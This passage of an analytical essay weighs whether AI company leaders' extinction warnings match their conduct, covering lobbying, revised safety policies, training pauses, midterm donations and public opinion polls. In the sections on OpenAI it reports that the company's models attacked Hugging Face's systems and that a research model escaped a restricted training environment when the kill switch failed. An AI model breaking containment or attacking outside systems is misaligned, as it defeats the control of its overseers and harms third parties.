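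Amodei's best example of what insiders know concerns biological weapons. He wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help a would-be attacker, and had detected and blocked possible attempts to misuse them. An outside scientist cannot see such attempts unless the company reports them. His best example of insiders' influence is California's SB 53. He says Anthropic played a key role in getting it passed when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version.

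Ordinary employees have influence too. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for staff of the leading AI companies, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, compared with almost half of those on the 2024 employee letter. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. He gave other reasons for his change of mind, and nobody outside the company can say how much the signatures contributed, but a chief executive can hardly ignore more than 500 of his own staff. If those employees had all followed Bengio's advice before July, they could not have put that pressure on him.

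Mowshowitz thinks that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, a reader's verdict should depend on how hard the problem is. Anthropic might be able to provide what is needed if AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about it, but if the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company is ahead.

Even if Amodei is right about the race to the top, his argument justifies building AI but not necessarily speaking for those who fear it. Anthropic could stay at the frontier, publish what it knows and let other people explain how frightened the public should be. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would help by giving outsiders who hold no shares in the company some of what its employees know. But a company head who said nothing would be hiding a belief that matters to everyone,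 and critics would attack him for that as well.

### Who else could speak

The main alternatives to company heads are former employees, independent scientists and official scientific panels. Each lacks something that a company head has.

| Speaker | Knowledge of unreleased models | Independence from AI companies | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Detailed and current | None | Very wide |
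| Former employees | Detailed, but soon out of date | High if they have given up their shares | Occasionally very wide |
| Independent scientists | Mostly what companies disclose | Usually high | Wide for Hinton and Bengio, narrow for most others |
| Official panels | Mostly what companies disclose | High, though governments influence who sits on them | Mainly governments |

Former employees come closest to combining knowledge with independence. Coxon could describe what his colleagues had been saying that summer, and he had given up a great deal by resigning. But a resignation makes news only once, and the person who resigned no longer learns what happens inside the company. Some also take work that depends on public concern about AI. Adler, for example, co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His stake is much smaller than Amodei's, and it doesn't make his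 criticism wrong.

Independent scientists can keep speaking for decades and can ask for things that would hurt the companies. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026). Such disclosure would also reduce the scientists' main disadvantage, that they learn about most incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. How much attention they get often depends on events at the companies. When AFP (2026) interviewed Bengio in September about losing control of AI, it introduced his warning by mentioning the recent resignations.

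Official panels are slower, and their members have to agree on a text. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts for some thirty governments and first published in full in January 2025, reviews the evidence and recommends no particular policy. The General Assembly told the UN's scientific panel, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity, to be "non-prescriptive". This caution makes it harder to accuse a panel of selling something. It also makes a panel unlikely to tell the public, as Coxon did, that companies are gambling with their lives.

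These alternatives are less separate than they appear in the table. Bengio chaired the international report, co-chairs the UN panel, runs LawZero and is one of the two scientists whom journalists most often ask about extinction. If his opponents discredited him, all of these projects would suffer at once, much as the case for AI safety can suffer from Anthropic's reputation.

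## Whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings

The four views of the company heads differ most on what their companies will do when safety costs money. Someone who believes Altman and Amodei expects OpenAI and Anthropic to accept real losses to reduce the danger. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising, or a bid for protection, expects the companies to fight any rule that would restrain them. Many critics who fear extinction expect the same, though they tend to blame competition more than dishonesty. Readers can compare these expectations with the companies' lobbying, donations, promises and model releases since 2023.

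### What would count as a costly signal

A costly signal is one that an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in 1973, with the example of job applicants who earn a degree partly to prove an ability that employers can't see.

Suppose an act costs a company C and brings it R in goodwill from customers, staff and regulators. A company that is only positioning itself will act if R is greater than C. A company that sincerely fears its technology also gains V, the value it places on making a catastrophe less likely, so it will act if R + V is greater than C. The act separates the two companies only when

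R < C < R + V

Suppose, using invented figures, that the goodwill is worth $50 million to each company and the added safety is worth another $200 million to the sincere one alone. Both companies will take a safety measure that costs $10 million, and only the sincere one will take a measure that costs $100 million. Neither will take one that costs $400 million, so refusing it is no evidence of insincerity.

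V also depends on what the act achieves. If a company stops training and its rivals carry on, a catastrophe may be no less likely, in which case V is close to zero. A law that binds every company would achieve more, so a sincere company should prefer the law to stopping alone.

A sincere company should therefore behave differently from a positioning company in four areas. It would support binding rules on its own models even when a legislature was about to pass them, while a positioning company would praise regulation in general and oppose actual bills. It would give political money to candidates who want such rules. It would keep a safety promise after doing so began to hurt its business, or replace the promise with an equally strict one. It would also sometimes hold back a model that was ready to sell, whereas a positioning company would delay only models that were already behind schedule.

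### OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known lobbying concerned the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued that officials should not treat its general-purpose models, including GPT-3, as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also objected to an amendment on AI-generated text and images that people might mistake for human work, and asked for exemptions for minor uses such as drafting job descriptions.

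In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a text that left out the amendment and placed lighter duties on the makers of large general models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the text.

The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headline suggests. OpenAI wrote it eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, and the dispute was about everyday uses of AI, not extinction. Altman also told the senators that the models of 2023 did not need a licence, which fits what his company had told Brussels. But in May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark. OpenAI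 told Time that it had commented at the request of European policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

California's SB 1047 was a better test because it dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. The bill would have required less than the licence Altman had proposed to the Senate, but OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon wanted the federal government to make the rules.

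That is a respectable reason if the company then presses for strict federal rules. In March 2025, however, OpenAI asked the White House for pre-emption (federal law overriding state laws) and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom, without naming the bill, to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed a European code of practice or an agreement with federal testers. OpenAI had asked for a strict rule before any legislature was close to passing one, then sought lighter rules once a legislature was. The change of government in Washington explains some of this, but not the 2024 letter, which came before it.

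In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to that share. In April 2025 OpenAI amended its main safety policy to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

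The best evidence that OpenAI's conduct matches its warnings is a pause in training that it announced on 18 August 2026. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's stated reasons were that its models had attacked Hugging Face's systems in July and that tests suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

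OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models came at a bad time for its business. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) noted that OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its growth. Its quarterly revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it monitored. If that estimate is right, the monitoring may be better evidence of concern than the pause, because the company has to keep paying for it.

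Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Liu reported that some commenters suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and that outsiders could not easily tell the difference. Legal concerns could also explain the pause, since a company whose models have just broken into another firm's computers has reason to stop regardless of its views on extinction risk.

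OpenAI paused training again in September (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering around a restricted training environment and escaped, and the kill switch failed. Publicity is an unconvincing motive for either pause, because each time OpenAI had to admit that it had failed to contain its models.

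### Anthropic

Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047, though more favourable than OpenAI or Google. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, including by dropping a new state agency and the power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

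Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. Complying would require little of the company, which already published a safety plan, but the endorsement was politically riskier. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October, and a company that only wanted to look responsible might have chosen a cause that irritated the White House less.

Amodei had also opposed the administration's allies on pre-emption, arguing in the New York Times in June 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate later removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A year later, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. By October it was showing Congress a draft bill that included such a power but set a very high bar for using it. The bill would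 also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic has supported regulation more steadily than OpenAI has, but, like OpenAI's, its positions on legal text have been more cautious than its stated principles.

The most damaging item in Anthropic's record is the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

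Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish safety roadmaps, to issue a risk report every three to six months, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Outsiders may learn more from these reports, but the reports do not oblige the company to stop anything.

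Anthropic publicly cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons, in a statement that Firstpost quotes. In the policy itself, it argued that if one developer paused while careless ones moved ahead, this could lead to "a world that is less safe", as Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* reports. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company alone no longer made sense.

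Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and no American law restrained them then, so anyone could have made the argument against pausing alone on the day the company promised to do so. Its models had since come closer to the levels at which the promise might apply, and competition meant the company would lose more by keeping it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. At the very least, a company's voluntary promise is weak evidence until the company has lost something by keeping it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

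In the same year Anthropic did hold back a finished model. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company gave up sales but gained a striking advertisement for the model's power, so both explanations fit. Its quarrel with the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons, also in February 2026, is a clearer case of an expensive refusal, because it cost Anthropic government business. But that refusal concerned how people use AI, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic fears extinction.

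### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is harder to judge because its parent company, Google, does most of the lobbying. Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but he does not decide what Google tells legislators. Google opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House, as OpenAI had, for a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced models. It took no prominent position of its own on SB 53, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps fund, lobbied against the bill.

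Google DeepMind published its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company said it might adopt some of the measures only if other developers did the same. That month Google also dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Hassabis and a colleague defended the decision in a post that referred to global competition for leadership in AI.

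Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, some weeks before it published any safety information about the model. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it had kept its commitments. The company could easily have avoided the delay, so the delay is poor evidence of deep concern, though haste could explain it as well as indifference.

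All of this fits a company that gives its AI chief's fears little influence over its lobbying. Hassabis may be entirely sincere, but his case shows that a signature can reveal little about a firm when the signer does not control it.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 elections, the companies' leaders could spend money to support the rules they said they wanted. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups connected with the industry. Much of the money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

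Leading the Future, the larger of the two main networks, launched in August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna promised $50 million. This was an executive's and investors' money, not OpenAI's.

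Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, on condition that nobody use the money to influence an election. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), however, described the first gift as backing for candidates. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC side, where no such condition applied.

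The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records shortly before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

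Brockman's gift is hard to reconcile with Altman's warnings. Brockman, the second most prominent person at OpenAI, helped pay for a campaign against legislators who wanted binding rules on AI, while Altman, his chief executive, was telling the Security Council that people could lose control of the future. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that at the end of September Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, cites internal messages and attributes the decision to pressure from employees. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was criticizing its results and did not commit OpenAI to anything.

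Anthropic gave its money where a sincere company would. But $40 million was a small sacrifice. By August the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it earned that much in about five and a half hours. A company could spend that amount for its reputation alone, and Sacks would add that Anthropic was buying rules that suited it. Where the money went is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than how much it gave.

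### Claims and acts compared

| Company | What its leaders said | What the company or its leaders did | Costly? | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government should license the most capable models (2023) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) and sought pre-emption (2025) | No, it avoided costs | A real preference for federal rules, though the company proposed only voluntary ones |
| OpenAI | It would devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI (2023) | Reportedly gave far less and dissolved the team (2024) | No | Changed research plans |
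| OpenAI | It would stop if it found something it did not understand (2023) | Paused some training twice (2026) | Yes, by an unknown amount | Legal danger after the incidents, or trouble with the training |
| OpenAI | People could lose control of the future (2026) | Its president gave about $25 million to opponents of strict rules | Yes for him, but in the wrong direction | A personal view that Altman does not share |
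| Anthropic | Powerful models need testing and audits (2023) | Endorsed SB 53 (2025) | Politically, yes | The law mostly required what it already did |
| Anthropic | It would pause if safeguards fell behind (2023) | Removed the promise (2026) | No, it avoided costs | A belief that pausing alone does not help |
| Anthropic | AI needs stronger safeguards (2026) | Gave $40 million to Public First Action | Slightly | Goodwill, or rules that suit it |
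| Anthropic | Advanced models could help attackers | Restricted Mythos Preview (2026) | Yes, in lost sales | Advertising the model's power |
| Google DeepMind | Extinction risk should be a global priority (2023) | Its parent opposed SB 1047 and sought pre-emption | No | Hassabis does not control Google's lobbying |

The companies' conduct partly matches their warnings. A company that was only positioning itself would probably not have paused its largest training run while its investors were complaining, or started a dispute with the White House over a state law. But such expensive acts are few, and nearly all of them can also be explained without concern about safety. When the companies could save money by opposing a rule or rewriting a promise, they usually did, though Anthropic did so less often than the others.

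The table leaves out the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Amodei, Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai signed it, but so did Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Signing it therefore doesn't distinguish people who warn of extinction from people who don't.

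### Whether one company can slow down alone

The companies' main defence is that one company stopping would not make the world safer, because less careful rivals would carry on. By early 2026 all three had written some version of this argument into their safety policies, making some of their commitments depend on what their competitors did.

A small example shows how much the defence can excuse. Suppose two companies each give a score of 4 to both slowing down, 2 to both racing, and 1 to slowing down alone. If racing alone scores 3, each company will slow down as long as it is sure the other will, which is roughly how company heads describe themselves. If racing alone scores 5, each will race whatever the other does. In either case, a law that slows both companies gives each a score of 4, rather than the 2 it gets if both race. A company that believes its own defence therefore has a strong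 reason to campaign for binding rules.

The defence therefore works fairly well for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which came twelve days after its first gift to a group that campaigns for regulation. It does not work for OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047, because the bill would have bound their American rivals too. No American law binds China, which is a serious objection to a long halt. But SB 1047 would have required safety plans and audits, and it is hard to see how these would have lost the United States its lead.

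There is some evidence that one company can influence the others. GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But companies and legislators copied the less demanding part of these policies. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety plan, but not to promise a pause.

OpenAI's pauses are the closest there has been to a test of whether one company's pause would lead others to stop. In September its representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development, according to ABC News. No joint pause had followed by early December, which supports the view that an example alone will not stop the race. But OpenAI's own pauses were partial, and it had kept preparing its next models for release. The only companies that could try a longer pause are the ones that call it useless,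 and nobody has yet seen how competitors would respond if a leading company stopped for long enough to lose its place.

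## What the public believed and whom it trusted

A company head who thinks slowing down alone is useless needs laws that slow his rivals too, and elected governments are more likely to pass such laws if voters want them. The warnings' effect on public opinion is therefore important. Pollsters have tracked both fear of AI and distrust of its makers, mostly in the United States, but they have rarely examined how one affects the other.

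### Opinion around the 2023 statement

On 2 June 2023, three days after CAIS published the 2023 statement, the American think tank Rethink Priorities began asking the public about it. It recruited 2,503 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and kept the 2,407 who completed the questions and passed its attention checks. After adjusting the results to match the US population, it estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the researchers asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

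A majority of respondents accepted the statement. The researchers describe showing it to them but do not mention showing them who had signed it. Some will have known from the news, but most probably judged the statement without thinking much about the signatories.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a second survey, in which 342 of 1,101 people disagreed and explained why in their own words. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups expected people to keep AI under control or pointed to its benefits. Many of those who disagreed objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad."

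None of the reported themes concerned the signatories' motives. The closest was a complaint that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which is a charge of credulity rather than greed. Journalists had raised the suspicion on the first day that the statement was marketing, but this does not seem to have been a common reason for the public to reject it. However, respondents who saw no names had nobody to suspect, and Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

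People could also agree with the statement without worrying much about AI day to day. In June, 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects on their daily lives "only a little bit" or less, compared with 71% in April. An adult picked at random in June would have a 52% chance of being more worried than one picked at random in April, where 50% would mean no change. The publicity around the statement therefore made hardly any difference to everyday worry, at least in the first few days.

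Estimates of the danger depended heavily on how researchers asked for them, so few people can have had a settled estimate in mind. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 66% chose "not at all likely" from a list of verbal answers about extinction. In June the researchers asked for a percentage instead, and only about 13% of adults would have answered zero. The median was 15%, the mean 26% and the most common answer about 1%.

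The longest series of comparable polls comes from YouGov. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, "if at all", that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. The pause letter had appeared shortly before, so some respondents may already have heard warnings about AI. In another poll that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

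Americans' concern about extinction fell over the twenty months in which Altman and Amodei became famous for their warnings. It was 43% when YouGov (2023) put the question to 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, and 39% in a YouGov poll in 2024. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% in another YouGov survey, which ran from 27 November to 3 December 2024. Chance cannot explain a ten-point fall in samples of this size.

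The drop in concern doesn't prove that the warnings backfired. Millions of people tried ChatGPT in those months and may have found it less frightening than they expected. The polls also can't show what would have happened if the company heads hadn't spoken out. Concern might have fallen further, or it might have fallen less with Hinton and Bengio as the main public voices.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

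Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely in 2023 to think AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a YouGov poll that August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans held this view, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the Florida radio station WIOD.

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more concerned. A YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September shows a similar division by party. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*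 (2026).

Liberals and conservatives could hear the same company heads, so the warnings alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned. Conservatives may have discounted the warnings because politicians they trusted told them to. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and David Sacks, then his adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Liberals may have become more afraid of a powerful technology once a president they disliked was in charge of regulating it, which would have raised their concern even if Altman and Amodei had said nothing. The makeup of each group may also have changed, since YouGov did not follow the same people from 2023 to 2026.

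Most of the liberals' change seems to have come late. Concern among all adults had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, which would be hard to explain if liberals had already been moving steadily towards 61%. The 2023 statement is therefore an unlikely cause. Events in 2025 and 2026, including the release of much more capable models, are more likely causes.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people" and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

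Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) is the most useful of these polls because it covers both the danger of AI and the people who speak about it. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

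The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% from 2023 can't be read as a trend, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about the end of the human race. More people will say they are concerned about the first, because it is a much weaker prospect. In both polls, "concerned" could mean that a person thinks extinction is likely, or only that it would be dreadful.

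Amodei and Altman asked in September for something close to what most people wanted by October. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. People in both major parties shared the concern.

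This evidence is not enough to credit the company heads with the shift in public opinion. The news of the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' appeal for a slowdown came within a few weeks of one another. All three pushed opinion in the same direction, and no poll separates their effects. Unease about AI had also been growing for years. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Euronews (2026) reported these figures in August, before the slowdown appeal.

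Quinnipiac's polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the September warnings. In September 2026, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, nearly the same share as in March. The warnings evidently did not transform people's general view of AI, though they may have affected what people thought about human survival.

Extinction was not necessarily what troubled people most. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. A 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI in 2025, existential risk came last in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children came first. A respondent can tick "very concerned" about human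 survival and still vote on the price of food, because answering a poll doesn't require choosing between the two.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Amodei has warned of both dangers for years, but his and Altman's most dramatic warnings in 2026 were about loss of control, the danger fewer respondents chose.

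### Concern and distrust in the same people

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% had a lot.

Many people must therefore have been both worried and distrustful. If 73% were concerned, 27% were not, or gave no answer. If 74% were distrustful, 26% were not. Even if those 27% and 26% were entirely different people, together they would make up only 53% of the public. The remaining 47% must hold both views:

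73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

This is the minimum overlap. It would be about 54% if the two views were unrelated, and could be as high as 73% if every concerned person was also distrustful. Rounding and sampling error could shift these figures slightly.

| Share of adults | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned and distrustful | 47% | 73% |
| Concerned, not distrustful | 26% | 0% |
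| Distrustful, not concerned | 27% | 1% |
| Neither | 0% | 26% |

Distrust of company heads clearly does not stop people from fearing what those heads warn about, since at least 64% of the distrustful (47 out of 74) were concerned. But the totals don't show whether distrust weakened the warning. If the overlap between distrust and concern was as small as possible, everyone who was not distrustful was concerned, and the distrustful were much less likely to be. If it was as large as possible, almost all the distrustful were concerned and nobody else was. Both extremes are implausible, but the distrustful could still have been either more or less likely than others to be concerned.

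It would make sense for distrustful people to be more afraid, because anyone who thinks a chief executive is careless or greedy has good reason to worry about the AI he is building. Such a person might be frightened by Altman's conduct and ignore his speeches, and a pollster would still count them as concerned.

### Trusted to warn, or trusted to manage

Most polls about company heads ask about trust in general. In November 2026, for example, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Respondents could have been thinking of the leaders' honesty, competence, politics or treatment of workers, none of which is quite the same as believing an executive who says his product is dangerous.

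Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. In May 2026 the firm showed people a warning by Elon Musk, who runs an AI company himself, about existential danger and let them respond in their own words. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. They could accept his warning without wanting him to deal with the danger, which is roughly the position of the safety researchers who believe in extinction risk but do not want Anthropic to speak for them.

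In a survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, people were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as a chief executive or a government leader to tell the truth about AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Edelman was mainly interested in how employers should introduce AI at work, and the result may not carry over to extinction risk, because respondents' peers know very little about it.

There is little sign that the executives who warned most often earned extra trust, as they should have if the public treated the warnings as statements against interest. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 young people about nine industry leaders. According to TechSpot, 24% trusted Amodei and 26% trusted Google's Sundar Pichai, who has warned far less. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir had the lowest figure TechSpot listed, at 19%. However, many respondents may not have known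 who Amodei was, so his low score may not reflect what they thought of his warnings.

The warnings may have reduced public goodwill toward the industry somewhat. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued in March that bleak forecasts from Altman and Karp worked well for fundraising but were a "scary pitch to consumers". It cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Amodei denies that warnings are the main reason for such figures. The poll can't be used to settle the disagreement, because voters gave their opinion of AI but not their reasons for it.

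Trust in the companies may matter less for legislation than either side supposes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found strong support for regulating AI in all of them. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. The American figures fit this. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so by the same arithmetic as before, at least 60% of adults both distrusted the companies' leaders and wanted such standards. Company heads had asked for outside testing since 2023, and people who distrusted them wanted it too, perhaps because of that distrust.

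### The same warning from different speakers

The messenger effect is how much a speaker's identity changes people's belief in a message. To measure it, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning, changing only the name attached. The classic persuasion experiments did this with criminals and politicians as the supposed speakers. Nobody seems to have done it for extinction risk with, say, Altman, Hinton and an unnamed author.

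The closest equivalent for AI is a series of focus groups by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, in late July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

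The full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out between the July and August rounds. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with that story. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", and what had looked like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

This fits YouGov's finding that concern had risen among liberals but not conservatives, and it suggests that an event can reach people whom a chief executive cannot. But the test didn't isolate the effect of the incident, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The groups were also small, and the firm was looking for an effective case for safety rules. The test compared executives with an incident, so a warning from Bengio might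 have failed with conservatives too. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, which makes the choice of speaker less important for anyone who mainly wants the policies.

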